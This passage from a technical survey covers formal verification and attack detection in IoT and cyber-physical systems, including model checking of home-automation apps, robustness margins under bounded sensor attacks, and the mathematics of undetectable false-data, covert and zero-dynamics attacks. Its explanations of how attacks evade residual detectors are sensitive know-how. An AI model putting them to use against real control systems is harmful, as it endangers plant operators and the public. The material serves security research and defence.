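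An app that violates a property may be doing what its user wants. When Celik and colleagues asked about the flagged apps in a user forum, one user explained that his flood sensor sounded an alarm when there was no water so that he would know when to water his Christmas trees.

*IoTSan* (Nguyen, Song and colleagues, 2018) checked 150 apps against 45 properties and also modelled devices that fail or lose their connection. It found 147 violations across 76 configurations, 135 from the apps and their settings and 12 from failures. In the longest chain, four apps together unlocked the front door at night. Switching off the lights changed the house to night mode, and an app that was supposed to unlock the door only on request also unlocked it whenever the mode changed.

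Most of the violations (97) came from settings chosen by seven student volunteers. Five of the seven set up a thermostat app to run the heater and the air conditioner at once, because the app's description mentioned both. Nguyen and colleagues also found that none of the apps checked whether a device had carried out a command. The engine controller in the previous section had the same flaw, so a single dropped command could ruin the engine.

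Neither tool models the heater's effect on the room. In Soteria, apps interact through a device they share or through a common setting such as "away" mode, so the heater and the window have no connection. IoTSan lets any sensor event happen at any time, including a sudden rise in temperature, so it can find that the window may open in an empty house. But it would report this even if nothing in the house could warm the room, and the path would not include the heater.

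Ding and Hu's tool, IoTMon, looks for the physical links directly. It extracts triggers and actions from each app's code and uses language-processing software to identify the physical quantities involved from the app's description. Ding and Hu derived seven channels from 217 keywords: temperature, humidity, illumination, location, motion, smoke and leakage. If one app's action and another app's trigger share a channel, the tool joins them into a chain. Among 185 official apps, it found 162 chains and rated 37 as highly risky. The rating measures how far a chain departs from the behaviour of single official apps, so it ranks chains for a person to review but does not establish that any of them is dangerous. The tool also ignores the size of a physical effect, so a lamp that gives off a little heat and a two-kilowatt heater would both count as links to the temperature rule.

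### Too many states

The number of states is the product of the number of values each part can take. Twenty on/off devices have 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, and each further device doubles that. Researchers call this growth state explosion. Devices with numerical values make it worse. In an example from Celik and colleagues, a thermostat with 45 settings and a power meter with 100 levels have 4,500 combinations between them. Soteria reduces the number of states by tracing which values the code uses. If an app only sets the thermostat to 68 °F, the model needs two states, "68" and "anything else", instead of 45.

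Considering different orders of events further multiplies the checking time. Nguyen and colleagues measured this on a harmless system with two apps and seven devices. When their model allowed every interleaving of events, the check took 1 second for one external event, 56.5 seconds for two and 139 minutes for three. They stopped the four-event run after a week. When they instead assumed that everything set off by one external event finishes before the next arrives, checking seven events took 16 seconds. In a few small systems, the model with this assumption missed no violation that the full model found, but they did not prove that this always holds.

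Even with the shortcut, checking a system with five apps and ten devices took 6.6 seconds for six events, nearly six hours for ten and more than 23 hours for eleven. A clean result therefore applies only to attacks up to a certain length, and even for those it is not quite a proof. IoTSan saves memory by storing a short code for each state, so it can skip an unchecked state whose code matches that of an earlier one.

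IoT-LySa, defined in *Tracing where IoT data are collected and aggregated* (Bodei, Degano and colleagues, 2016), is a process calculus with an analysis that avoids enumerating states. The analysis tracks where data come from, how devices process them and where they go. It replaces numbers with abstract values that record only origin and processing, such as "an average of the four corner thermometers". These values are approximations because, as *Tool Supported Analysis of IoT* (2017) notes, nobody can tell from the code alone how many times a program will aggregate its data.

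The result includes every data flow that can happen, and perhaps some that cannot. If it contains no flow from a thermometer to a cooling system's controller, forging that thermometer's readings cannot affect the controller through the network. If it does contain one, that flow is a possible step in an attack. The analysis treats sensors only as sources of data, so it does not track how the cooled air changes the thermometers' readings.

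Bodei, Chessa and Galletta (2019), in *Measuring security in IoT communications*, use the calculus to compare the time and battery energy that defences require, but do not model attackers. Their example is a refrigerated storehouse with a thermometer in each corner. Two thermometers on the same side of the room should agree to within a small threshold, so comparing them can expose one false reading with little time or energy. If an attacker can falsify several readings, encryption is needed, which drains the batteries faster.

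### Coordinated attacks and a small monitor

*CRYSTAL framework* (Moradi, Abbaspour Asadollah and colleagues, 2024) includes the attacker in its model of the system. It represents each sensor, controller, actuator and physical process as an actor, an object with its own variables that interacts with other actors only through timed messages. A single attack either injects a message into a channel or makes a component misbehave, and a coordinated attack does both. Each single attack has a target, a false message and a time. A script tries combinations of these values and runs a model checker on each.

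In one case study, two pneumatic cylinders pick up an object and put it down elsewhere, and they must never move at the same time. Of 3,037 single attacks, 383 violated a safety property. Moradi and colleagues then paired attacks that were harmless alone. Of 8,010 pairs, 275 succeeded according to the paper's breakdown, though its stated total is 281. In one successful pair, a false message indicates to cylinder B's controller that cylinder A has finished, so B starts to move. Six time units later, a compromised sensor falsely reports that B has finished too, and A's controller starts A while B is still moving.

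They also modelled a simplified version of the Secure Water Treatment testbed, in which 29 attacks succeeded, three of them coordinated. A pump that empties one of the tanks starts only if another controller requests it and the tank's sensor reports a high level. To drain a tank that is already low, an attacker must forge both the request and the sensor reading, which an attack tree represents as an AND node. A designer who tested only single faults would miss this attack and conclude that the pump was safe.

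The framework also reuses the state space as a monitor. With all attacks switched off, the model checker generates every state of the healthy system. Another program then removes the steps that are invisible on the network and merges states, without changing the set of visible traces. This reduces the model from 543 states to 187 for the water system, and from 799 to 125 for a room with heating and cooling. The monitor follows this reduced model while the system runs. It raises an alarm when a reading does not fit the model and drops commands that do not fit it.

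In simulations of the attacks that had succeeded at design time, the monitor detected about 76% for the cylinders, 55% for the room and 51% for the water system. Which attacks it missed depended on what it could observe. For the room, it detected all 68 attacks on the controller but only 52 of the 128 on the sensor, because it accepts any false reading that the healthy system could have produced at that moment. After a reading of 21, for example, the next may be 20, 21 or 22, so an attacker can send any of these undetected, but a forged 24 triggers the alarm. For the cylinders, it detected every attack on a sensor alone but none of the 87 on a cylinder alone, because a compromised cylinder moves without sending a wrong command over the network.

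Some of the 128 "successful" sensor attacks on the room may have had no physical effect. As printed, the property meant to keep the room's temperature in range applies to the controller's latest reading, not to the actual temperature. A forged reading of 25 violates it immediately, even if the room is at a comfortable 22.

### What a few levels leave out

All of these models simplify the physics. In CRYSTAL's water system, the two large tanks have three normal levels (low, medium and high) and the small one has two. In the heater example above, the temperature rises by exactly 2 degrees every ten minutes for as long as the heater is on. A real room loses more heat as it gets warmer, so a better model is

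T(t) = 20 + H (1 − e^(−t/τ))

where H is the most that the heater can add and τ describes how slowly the room responds. Suppose that τ is 60 minutes. If H is 10 degrees, the room passes 25 degrees after about 42 minutes and the window opens. If H is 5, the temperature approaches 25 but never exceeds it, and the unsafe path does not exist. But if an oven in the same room can add another 3 degrees, the two together cross the threshold in about an hour, although neither could do so alone. A model that contains only "heater on" and "room gets hot" cannot distinguish these three cases.

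Ozmen, Celik and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities*, measured how much this matters in a real house with 14 actuators, six sensors and 39 apps. Their tool, IoTSeer, represents each command and sensor as a hybrid automaton, a machine with a few modes and differential equations within each mode. The team set the parameters, which include the distance between devices, using about 30 minutes of data per actuator. The tool found 16 policy violations, and the team reproduced all of them in the house. Earlier methods for finding physical interactions found two of the 16 in the same house and reported 18 false ones. For example, they wrongly linked the oven to the window and missed that a robot vacuum cleaner can set off a motion sensor. In one of the team's scenarios, the vacuum starts when the owner leaves, and its movement unlocks the patio door. The comparison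 covers one house and uses the team's own policies, so the ratio may not carry over to other homes.

IoTSeer's hybrid automata model the physics in more detail, but no algorithm can decide every safety question about such automata. IoTSeer therefore uses falsification, an optimisation-guided search for a run that violates the policy. Checking a policy on four interacting apps takes about 21 seconds. The search can find an attack but cannot prove that none exists. A model checker can prove this, but only for its coarser model.

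An alternative is to monitor the house at run time. IoTSafe (Ding, Hu and Cheng, 2021) does this by capturing physical interactions and enforcing safety policies on them. Ozmen and colleagues object that a run-time system often cannot identify what caused a reading, since a motion sensor responds to both vacuum cleaners and people. Blocking a command can also be dangerous, for instance if it keeps a door locked during a fire.

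Coarse levels also limit which attacks a model can represent. In the three-level water tank, an attacker who shifts a reading by 5 centimetres either leaves the reported level unchanged or moves it by a whole level. The model cannot represent how close the tank is to overflowing, or how much of that margin the shift uses up.

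## Measuring how much safety a bounded sensor attack removes

If an attacker shifts the reading in the first section's water tank by 5 cm, the tank still cannot overflow, but the level can come within 1.5 cm of the rim instead of staying at least 6.5 cm below it. A verdict of "safe" is correct in both cases, so it doesn't show how much of the margin is lost. *Measuring Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems under Sensor Attacks*, by Xiang, Lanotte, Tini, Chong and Merro, measures this loss. Unlike the process calculus for attacks, which some of them had also worked on, their framework limits how much an attacker can change a sensor reading but not when. It also describes the plant with differential equations, so time is continuous.

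### A cooling system as a hybrid program

A hybrid program combines ordinary program steps for the controller with differential equations for the plant. It has seven constructs:

| Construct | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x := e | set x to the value of e |
| x := ∗ | set x to any real number |
| ?Q | continue only if Q is true |
| x′ = f(x) & Q | follow the differential equation for any length of time, as long as Q stays true |
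| α ; β | run α, then β |
| α ∪ β | run either α or β |
| α∗ | repeat α any number of times, including none |

A simple cooling system can serve as an example. In the program below, T is the true temperature in degrees, s is the sensor reading, h is the change in temperature per minute, and t is a clock:

ctrl = s := T ; ((?s ≥ 100 ; h := −1) ∪ (?s < 100 ; h := 1)) ; t := 0

plant = (T′ = h, t′ = 1 & t ≤ 1)

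The controller takes a reading, cools if the reading is 100 or more, and otherwise lets the temperature rise. The clock ensures that the controller runs again after at most a minute. The whole system is (ctrl ; plant)∗.

Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is a logic for statements about such programs. The formula [α]ψ means that ψ is true after every run of α. A safety statement usually has the form "precondition → [program] postcondition". If the cooling system starts at 100 degrees or less and must stay below 105, the statement is:

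T ≤ 100 → [(ctrl ; plant)∗] T < 105

The proof uses the invariant T < 101. A temperature below 100 degrees rises by at most 1 degree before the next reading, and at 100 or above the controller cools. The result holds for any number of repetitions. It also holds between readings, because a run may end at any point within the minute. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, can check such proofs.

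A run that fails a test ends there and does not count, so a program with no complete runs satisfies every safety statement. A modeller who accidentally writes a test that no run can pass can therefore get a safety proof that is no evidence that the system is safe.

### An attack as one changed assignment

Hybrid programs often use a single variable for a physical quantity and for the controller's knowledge of it. Xiang, Fulton and Chong (2021), in *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, separate the two, as T and s do above. To add an attack, a modeller then changes only the assignment to s:

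- no attack: s := T
- unlimited attack: s := ∗
- attack of at most 0.3 degrees: s := ∗ ; ?(T − 0.3 ≤ s ≤ T + 0.3)

The 2021 paper uses the second form, and the later work on robustness adds the third. An arbitrary assignment followed by a test is a common way to write "any value in this set", and *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) also uses it. The plant is unchanged because a false reading affects the physics only through the controller.

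The attacker picks a new value in every repetition, so a proof has to cover constant shifts, slow drifts and every other pattern within the bound. The cooling system's safety statement is false under the unlimited attack, because the attacker can report 0 degrees forever, which makes the temperature rise without limit.

### Comparing the attacked system with the original

Xiang, Fulton and Chong call a system robustly safe if the original system satisfying its safety statement implies that the attacked system satisfies it too. Proving this does not require proving that the original is safe, which can be too difficult for a complicated machine. But a system that is unsafe even without an attack also meets this definition, so the result is useful only alongside other evidence that the original is safe.

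The proofs rely on program equivalence. Two programs are equivalent on a set of variables if every run of one has a matching run of the other that agrees on those variables at the start and after every repetition. If the original and attacked systems are equivalent on all the variables in the precondition and postcondition, any attacked run that ends in an unsafe state has a matching original run that ends in the same unsafe state, so robust safety follows.

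When an attack affects only a small part of the program, it can be enough to analyse that part. One case study is an anti-lock braking system, which switches the brake on and off to keep a wheel from locking. The system is not robustly safe with one wheel-speed sensor. With three, the controller uses the first sensor's reading if it equals either of the others, and otherwise uses the second's. One compromised sensor cannot change which value is chosen, so the rest of the program runs as it would without the attack, and the proof does not need to analyse tyre friction.

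This argument depends on perfect sensors. If small errors made the healthy readings differ slightly, the first reading would match neither of the others, and an attacker who controlled the second sensor would decide the result of every vote. A real design would have to compare readings within a tolerance, and an attacker could then shift the result by roughly that tolerance.

Another case study concerns MCAS, the flight-control software involved in two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. It pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single angle-of-attack sensor. Xiang, Fulton and Chong leave the aircraft's dynamics unspecified and model only the choice of reading. Boeing's proposed fix included comparing the two sensors. In the model, MCAS receives 0 if they disagree, and they prove that the fixed system is robustly safe when either sensor is compromised. However, their original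 model already lets one sensor return any value. Taken literally, their definition of an attack then allows both sensors to report the same false value, which the comparison would miss, so the result is better understood as covering one bad sensor at a time.

For attacks with effects that spread further, the proof uses a single program that runs two copies of the system, one of them attacked. Both copies make the same driver decisions and run for the same time, and the proof shows that chosen variables stay equal between them. A proof of this kind in KeYmaera X showed that a compromised interior thermometer cannot affect a car's speed, even if temperature and acceleration messages share a bus. The method assumes that the attacker can't change how often the controller runs.

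All of these results are yes-or-no answers about attacks of unlimited size. A system that relies on one sensor will often fail such a test, and the failure does not show whether a small shift in the sensor's reading would matter.

### Margins before and after an attack

Suppose a car must start braking at least 40 m from an obstacle and its controller starts braking at 60 m, leaving a 20 m margin. If an attacker makes the distance look 10 m longer than it is, the car starts braking at 50 m. It still stops in time, but it has lost half its margin, which a yes-or-no safety verdict would not show.

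Xiang, Lanotte and colleagues measure margins in two ways. For forward safety, they consider every state that a run can reach from the precondition and measure its signed distance to the unsafe set, which is negative if the state is itself unsafe. The forward margin is the smallest of these distances, or the value they approach if there is no smallest one.

Backward safety concerns where the system can start. The weakest precondition is the set of all starting states from which every run is safe. It is usually larger than the precondition the designer wrote. The backward margin is the smallest distance from a state in the designer's precondition to the edge of the weakest precondition.

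Robustness is the margin under attack divided by the margin without it. A value of 1 means the attack removes no safety by that measure, 0 means it removes the whole margin, and a negative value means the attacked system can become unsafe.

In the cooling system above, the temperature can approach 101 degrees and the limit is 105, so the forward margin is 4. With a shift of 0.3, the controller may let the temperature rise to just under 100.3, and another minute brings it to just under 101.3. The margin falls to 3.7, so the forward robustness is 3.7/4 = 0.925. The backward margin is 5 with or without the attack, so the backward robustness is 1. The system is safe from any start below 105 because the controller cools a system that starts hot, and a shift of 0.3 is too small to prevent this.

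A backward robustness of 1 can be misleading, though. With a shift of 3.9 degrees, the cooling system's forward margin is only 0.1, a robustness of 0.025, but its backward robustness is still 1 because every start below 105 remains safe. Just past 4 degrees, the attacker can take the system past the limit from any start, so both measures fail, but in this example only the forward measure drops beforehand.

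A ratio also leaves out the scale. Losing half of a 20 m margin leaves a car 10 m from the obstacle, while losing half of a 20 cm margin leaves it 10 cm away, yet the robustness is 0.5 in both cases. A designer therefore needs the margins too. With both the ratio and the margins, the designer can rank designs that all pass the yes-or-no test, see which sensor most needs protection, or work out how much earlier a car should brake.

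### Upper bounds on the loss

Calculating margins exactly requires the full set of states that the attacked system can reach, which is seldom as simple as in the cooling example. Xiang, Lanotte and colleagues therefore prove upper bounds on the loss, which they call simulation distances. In outline, the forward distance is a number d that makes this formula true:

precondition → [attacked system] ⟨original system⟩ |x − y| ≤ d

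The angle brackets mean that at least one run ends as described. The state of the attacked system is x, the state of a separate copy of the original is y, and both start from the same values. For every state the attacked system can reach, the original can therefore reach one within d of it. If every state the original can reach is at least F from danger, every state the attacked system can reach is at least F − d from danger, so the forward robustness is at least 1 − d/F.

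For the cooling system, d is 0.3 and the bound is exact. The backward distance similarly bounds starting states, so any start from which the attacked system can become unsafe lies within d of a start from which the original system can. Because the distances are formulas of dL, they can be proved with the logical rules of a proof system developed for this purpose.

The bounds are not always tight, partly because a distance between states counts every change, including harmless ones. If a false reading makes a car stop 30 m earlier than it otherwise would, its stopping position changes by 30 m, but the car is no less safe.

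### The vehicle and the water tank

Xiang, Lanotte and colleagues apply their measures to two case studies, an autonomous vehicle that has to avoid a collision and a water tank system. A vehicle can be provably safe and still have a margin of zero, which leaves no ratio to calculate. The car in the 2021 paper is an example. Let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the speed, A the acceleration and B the braking rate. Braking from speed v takes v²/(2B) metres, so the precondition is 2Bd > v². The controller may accelerate for another ε seconds only if it could still stop afterwards:

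2Bd > v² + (A + B)(Aε² + 2vε)

Every run ends with d > 0, and the safety statement is true. But a car that starts with barely enough distance can stop arbitrarily close to the obstacle, so any shift that makes the obstacle look further away, however small, can cause a collision.

*Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Abou El Wafa and Platzer, 2026) avoids such borderline statements by restricting the syntax of dL so that claims use strict inequalities (>) and assumptions use weak ones (≥). For the car, the precondition becomes 2Bd ≥ v². A car that starts exactly at its braking distance then stops at d = 0, so the claim d > 0 is false and the lack of a margin becomes obvious. True statements in the restricted logic remain true under sufficiently small changes, and the measured margins provide the size of those changes, which the logic does not specify.

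A designer can give this car a margin of r metres by replacing d with d − r in both the precondition and the controller's condition. Every run then ends with d > r. If an attacker can overstate the distance by at most δ metres, with δ < r, the car still stops more than r − δ metres from the obstacle. The forward robustness is therefore 1 − δ/r. For example, the car needs a margin of 4 m to keep three quarters of it under a 1 m shift.

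For the water tank in the first section, a 5 cm shift gives a forward robustness of 1.5/6.5, or about 0.23. The backward robustness is 1, as in the cooling system. The controller still drains the tank from 96 cm upwards, and one more filling step from any lower level ends below 98.5 cm, so every start up to the rim remains safe.

### Timing, neural networks and the size of the bound

These attacks last for the whole run. An attacker who can shift a reading only briefly may do much less harm. Combining a limit on the size of the shift with the time windows of the process calculus would give a more realistic class of attacks than either alone.

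The controllers in these examples are also only a few lines long, with a rule for each case. A neural network could enter a hybrid program as one large assignment from readings to commands, but a proof would then have to handle all of the network's arithmetic. The highway model in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) has a slot for the controller, which a network can fill. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) represents the network as a hybrid program. The network in its cruise-control example receives the true distance and speed, so a sensor attack would still have to be added.

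Most importantly, the framework takes the size of the attack as an input and does not explain why an attacker would stop at 0.3 degrees. The usual justification is that a larger shift would trigger an alarm. *Rampo* (2024), a method for finding vulnerabilities in control programs, also takes the limit as given and notes that attackers typically keep shifts small relative to sensor noise to avoid detection. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026) derives the tolerated deviation from the detector's threshold. A bound justified this way applies only if the attacker wants to stay hidden or the system responds to an alarm before the damage is done.

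A designer also cannot make the bound as small as they like. *False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) points out that however its detector is designed, some attacks are too small to notice. A lower threshold catches smaller attacks but causes more false alarms, which is why Urbina, Cardenas and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting The Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, relate the impact of undetected attacks to the rate of false alarms that operators will accept. A designer can use the forward margin to choose the threshold. The cooling system tolerates any shift of up to 4 degrees, so its detector only needs to stop larger shifts before the controller acts on them.

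## Attacks that no detector can see, and what extra sensors can guarantee

A detector limits the size of a sensor attack only if every large attack changes something it checks. Some attacks change nothing it checks, whatever their size, and for certain plants no detector can reliably tell them from normal operation. A guarantee must then come from something else, such as sensors that the attacker cannot corrupt.

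### Residuals and thresholds

Most detectors in control theory compare each reading with a prediction. Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, use an observer, a copy of the plant model that runs alongside the plant and predicts its readings. The residual is the difference between the reading and the prediction. In a common form, the observer also uses the residual to correct its own estimate of the state:

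r(k) = y(k) − C (A x̂(k−1) + B u(k−1))

x̂(k) = A x̂(k−1) + B u(k−1) + K r(k)

Here x̂ is the estimated state, and K determines how strongly a residual corrects it.

Disturbances and sensor noise keep the residual from being exactly zero, so the detector raises an alarm only when the residual exceeds a threshold. If the residual of a single sensor follows a normal distribution, a threshold of 1.96 standard deviations gives a false alarm on 5% of readings, or one every 20 seconds at one reading per second. At 3.29 standard deviations, false alarms come about every 17 minutes, but larger attacks go unnoticed. With several sensors, a chi-squared detector adds up the squared residuals, scaled by their variance when there is no attack. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues, in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, also sum over a window of recent steps, which makes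 small but persistent shifts easier to detect.

### False data that fit the model

The control centre of a power grid estimates the state of the grid from many meters at once. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, use a simplified linear model of the readings:

z = Hx + e

The vector z holds the readings, x the state variables (such as voltage angles) and e the meter errors. The matrix H depends on the layout of the grid and the properties of its lines. The control centre calculates the state that fits the readings best,

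x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹ HᵀW z

where W gives more weight to more accurate meters. It raises an alarm if the residual z − Hx̂ is too large.

Suppose that an attacker picks any vector c and adds a = Hc to the readings. The new estimate is

(HᵀWH)⁻¹ HᵀW (z + Hc) = x̂ + c

and the new residual is

z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This shifts the estimate by c but leaves the residual unchanged. No threshold on the residual can detect the attack, because the false readings fit the model as well as the true ones did.

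The smallest example is one temperature measured by two equally accurate thermometers. H is then a column of two ones, and the estimate is the average of the readings. If each thermometer has a standard error of 0.1 degrees, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate allows the readings to differ by about 0.28 degrees. Readings of 20.1 and 19.9 give an estimate of 20.0 and no alarm. If the attacker adds 5 degrees to both, the estimate becomes 25.0, but the readings still differ by 0.2, so no alarm sounds. If the attacker adds 5 degrees to only one, the readings differ by 5.2 or 4.8 and the alarm sounds, but the control centre can't tell which thermometer is wrong.

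An attacker can carry out a hidden attack on a large grid without access to every meter, because each state variable affects only a few meters. In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues could usually inject a chosen error into one state variable by changing 10 meters. But the attacker has to know H, which is generally hard to obtain, and change the readings before the control centre uses them.

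If a meter is protected so that the attacker cannot change it, the corresponding entry of Hc must be zero. If the protected meters alone determine the whole state, c must also be zero, so no perfectly hidden attack exists. In the example above, protecting one thermometer is enough.

### Hiding an attack in the plant's dynamics

In a system with a feedback loop, readings also have to fit the earlier readings and commands. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012) puts several kinds of attack into one framework by treating them all as extra inputs to the plant and its sensors. In a linear plant without noise, an attack is undetectable if the resulting readings are ones that the plant could have produced without it. Teixeira and colleagues compare what different attackers need:

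| Attack | Model knowledge | Data the attacker reads | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | none for the replay itself | the readings to be replayed | those readings, plus the plant |
| Covert | the full model | sensor and actuator data | readings and commands |
| Zero-dynamics | the exact plant model | none | commands |

In a replay attack, such as Stuxnet's, the attacker replaces current sensor readings with recorded ones while harming the plant. The observer's initial estimate does not match the recording, so the residual may be unusual at first. Weerakkody and colleagues give a condition under which this mismatch fades when the controller computes its commands from the estimated state. The probability of an alarm then returns to the normal false-alarm rate. If the attacker can replay only some of the sensors, the others may still reveal the attack.

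*A Decoupled Feedback Structure for Covertly Appropriating Networked Control Systems* (Smith, 2011) describes the covert attack, in which the attacker adds false commands, uses a model to calculate their effect on the readings, and subtracts that effect from the readings. For the water tank in the first section, replacing one "drain" command with "fill" leaves the level 4 cm higher than in a normal run. Subtracting 4 cm from every later reading hides the difference completely. After a second replacement, the level is 8 cm too high, and the tank can overflow while every reading stays in its normal range.

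A zero-dynamics attack changes only the commands. It uses directions in which the state can move without affecting any sensor. Consider a plant with two state variables and one sensor:

x₁(k+1) = x₂(k) + u(k)

x₂(k+1) = 0.5 x₂(k) − u(k)

y(k) = x₁(k)

Suppose the attacker adds −0.001 × 1.5ᵏ to the command at step k. The first reading changes by 0.001, the next by 0.0005, and the effect keeps halving (ignoring the controller's response to such tiny changes). But the deviation in x₂ grows by roughly half at every step and reaches 3.3 after 20 steps. The readings barely change because each command affects x₁ both directly and through x₂, and these two effects almost cancel.

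The factor 1.5 is a "zero" of this plant, which engineers can calculate from A, B and C. Teixeira and colleagues show that an attack along a zero smaller than 1 in size dies out, while one along a zero larger than 1 grows until the state is unsafe, unless the whole direction of movement lies inside the safe set. The attack depends on where the sensors are, and a second sensor on x₂ would expose it.

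### A secret signal in the commands

The defender can make a replay detectable by adding small random changes, called a physical watermark, to the commands. Replayed readings contain the plant's response to old changes instead of the latest ones. *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (2018) derives the distribution of the readings with and without a replay. In normal operation, subtracting the expected response to the watermark from a reading leaves only the noise. During a replay, it leaves the noise and the responses to both the old and new watermarks, which triples the variance if the watermark affects a reading about as much as the noise does.

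The random changes also make the control worse. When Weerakkody and colleagues tested a watermark on a simulated process with four water tanks, it raised the control cost by 30% at a 5% false-alarm rate.

A watermark also fails against attackers who know the model. The covert attacker at the water tank subtracts only the effect of the false commands, so the response to the watermark reaches the controller intact. *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (2011) states more generally that an attacker who knows the model and can add signals freely does not need to know the watermark.

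Weerakkody and colleagues therefore propose changing the model. Their "moving target" adds state variables and sensors to the plant, and a secret random sequence determines how these variables respond. The defense depends on keeping that sequence secret. In simulations, an attacker who knew the sequence stayed hidden, but one who knew only its statistical distribution was easy to detect.

### How many corrupted sensors a system can tolerate

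A controller that detects an attack may still not know the true reading. If two thermometers disagree, for example, it can tell that one has been attacked but not which one to trust. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) determines when a controller can recover the exact state even though an attacker has replaced some readings with arbitrary values.

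Their theorem concerns linear plants without noise. The controller can correct any q corrupted sensors exactly when every possible difference between two states eventually affects the readings of more than 2q sensors. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) gives an equivalent condition, that the plant must stay observable after any 2q sensors are removed, meaning that its state can still be calculated from the remaining sensors' readings over time.

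To prove this, suppose two different states both fit the received readings, each with at most q corrupted sensors. The true readings of the two states are then identical except at these sensors, of which there are at most 2q. Removing them would leave nothing to distinguish the states, so the plant would not be observable. Conversely, suppose two states produce different readings at only 2q sensors. If the first state is true, an attacker can corrupt half of these sensors so that their readings fit the second state, while the other half still fit the first. The same readings would arise if the second state were true and the attacker had corrupted the other half, so no algorithm can tell which half is corrupted.

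A system therefore always needs more than 2q sensors to tolerate q corrupted ones, though that number may not be enough. Two readings from a car's position sensor give both position and speed, but a speedometer never gives position. A car with two position sensors and ten speedometers can't tolerate even one corrupted sensor, because removing both position sensors makes the position unobservable. Such cases are mathematically exceptional. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all choices of A and C give the best possible tolerance, just under half of the sensors, but the matrices of engineered systems are not chosen at random.

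A better controller cannot overcome the limit. Fawzi and colleagues also prove that if some controller can stabilise the plant despite attacks on its sensors, the plant's state can be recovered despite those attacks. Designers can therefore work on estimating the state first, then pass the estimate to an ordinary controller.

Finding the state can require a lot of computation, because the optimal method looks for the smallest set of corrupted sensors that explains the readings, which is NP-hard in general. Fawzi and colleagues replace this with a convex problem that can be solved efficiently. Their method minimises the total size of the disagreements instead of their number, but it may correct fewer corrupted sensors.

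### Three thermometers and a median

For several thermometers that measure one temperature at one moment, the convex problem is to choose the x that minimises

|y₁ − x| + |y₂ − x| + |y₃ − x|

The solution is the median, the middle reading. It also works with noisy sensors. Let the true temperature be T, let honest readings be within ε of it, and let the attacker control one of three thermometers. If the false reading is higher than both honest ones, the median is the higher honest reading. If it is lower than both, the median is the lower honest reading. Otherwise, the false reading is itself the median, but it lies between two readings that are within ε of T. In every case:

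T − ε ≤ median ≤ T + ε

If the controller uses the median of three thermometers, an attacker who can set one reading to any value still cannot make the error larger than an honest thermometer's. With readings of 19.9, 20.1 and 500 degrees, the median is 20.1, while the average is 180. The attacker can still choose which honest reading the controller receives, and can therefore push the estimate steadily to one side within that error. The same argument applies to q corrupted sensors among 2q + 1.

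Unlike the exact-match vote in the anti-lock brake example, the median does not require honest sensors to agree exactly. It also turns an unlimited attack into a bounded one, which makes it useful for proofs about neural controllers, as the next section shows for a car.

These guarantees assume that the attacker corrupts at most q sensors and that the set of corrupted sensors stays fixed while the controller collects readings. Fawzi and colleagues justify the fixed set by noting that taking over a sensor usually takes far longer than estimating the state. Exact recovery also requires an accurate linear model and no noise. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) studies estimation with noise. *A secure state estimation algorithm for nonlinear systems under sensor attacks* (2020) extends the idea to nonlinear plants. Its algorithm also needs more than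 twice as many sensors as the attacker can corrupt, and a suitable observer for every large enough group of sensors. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) gives an exact condition for attacks on both sensors and actuators.

The number q is a security assumption and cannot be calculated from A and C. If three thermometers send their readings through the same compromised gateway, all three count as corrupted, and their median gives no protection.

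### A limit for every detector

The hidden attacks described so far evade detectors based on a plant model, but a neural network trained on years of data might find patterns that those detectors miss. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) therefore defines stealth against every possible detector, whether engineered or learned from data.

Let P be the probability distribution of the data in normal operation and Q the distribution under attack. Any detector raises an alarm when the data fall in some set D, so its false-alarm probability is P(D) and its probability of detecting the attack is Q(D). The largest value of Q(D) − P(D) over all sets D is the total variation distance between P and Q. Khazraei and colleagues call an attack ε-stealthy if this distance never exceeds ε, however long the detector collects data. If ε is 0.01, a detector that gives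 false alarms 5% of the time can detect the attack at most 6% of the time.

The total variation distance is hard to calculate for long sequences of readings, so they bound it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(Q/P) over attacked data:

advantage ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL))

An attack is therefore ε-stealthy if its KL divergence is at most log(1/(1 − ε²)), which is about 0.01 for ε = 0.1.

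The KL divergence adds up over time, so an attack that is hard to detect from one reading may be obvious from a thousand. If an attacker shifts independent, normally distributed readings by a tenth of their standard deviation, the best detector has an advantage of 4 percentage points after one reading and 89 after a thousand. To stay hidden indefinitely, the attacker has to make the attack's effect on the data shrink over time while the damage grows.

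A small KL divergence guarantees that an attack is stealthy, but an attack with a large one can still be hard to detect. Suppose an attack does nothing in 99% of runs and, in the other 1%, does something that is impossible in normal operation. Its KL divergence is infinite, yet it gives a detector an advantage of only 1 percentage point. Researchers still widely use KL divergence to measure stealth. *Decentralized Stealth Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), which studies several attackers at once, justifies this with a theorem about what happens as the number of observations goes to infinity. *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (2025) uses KL divergence for nonlinear systems but warns that it may be a poor measure over a limited time.

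### Why good control can hide an attack

Khazraei and colleagues consider an attacker who replaces the readings with those of a fake state. If the true state is x, the controller receives the readings for x − s, where s is an offset that the attacker chooses. The offset follows the plant's own dynamics.

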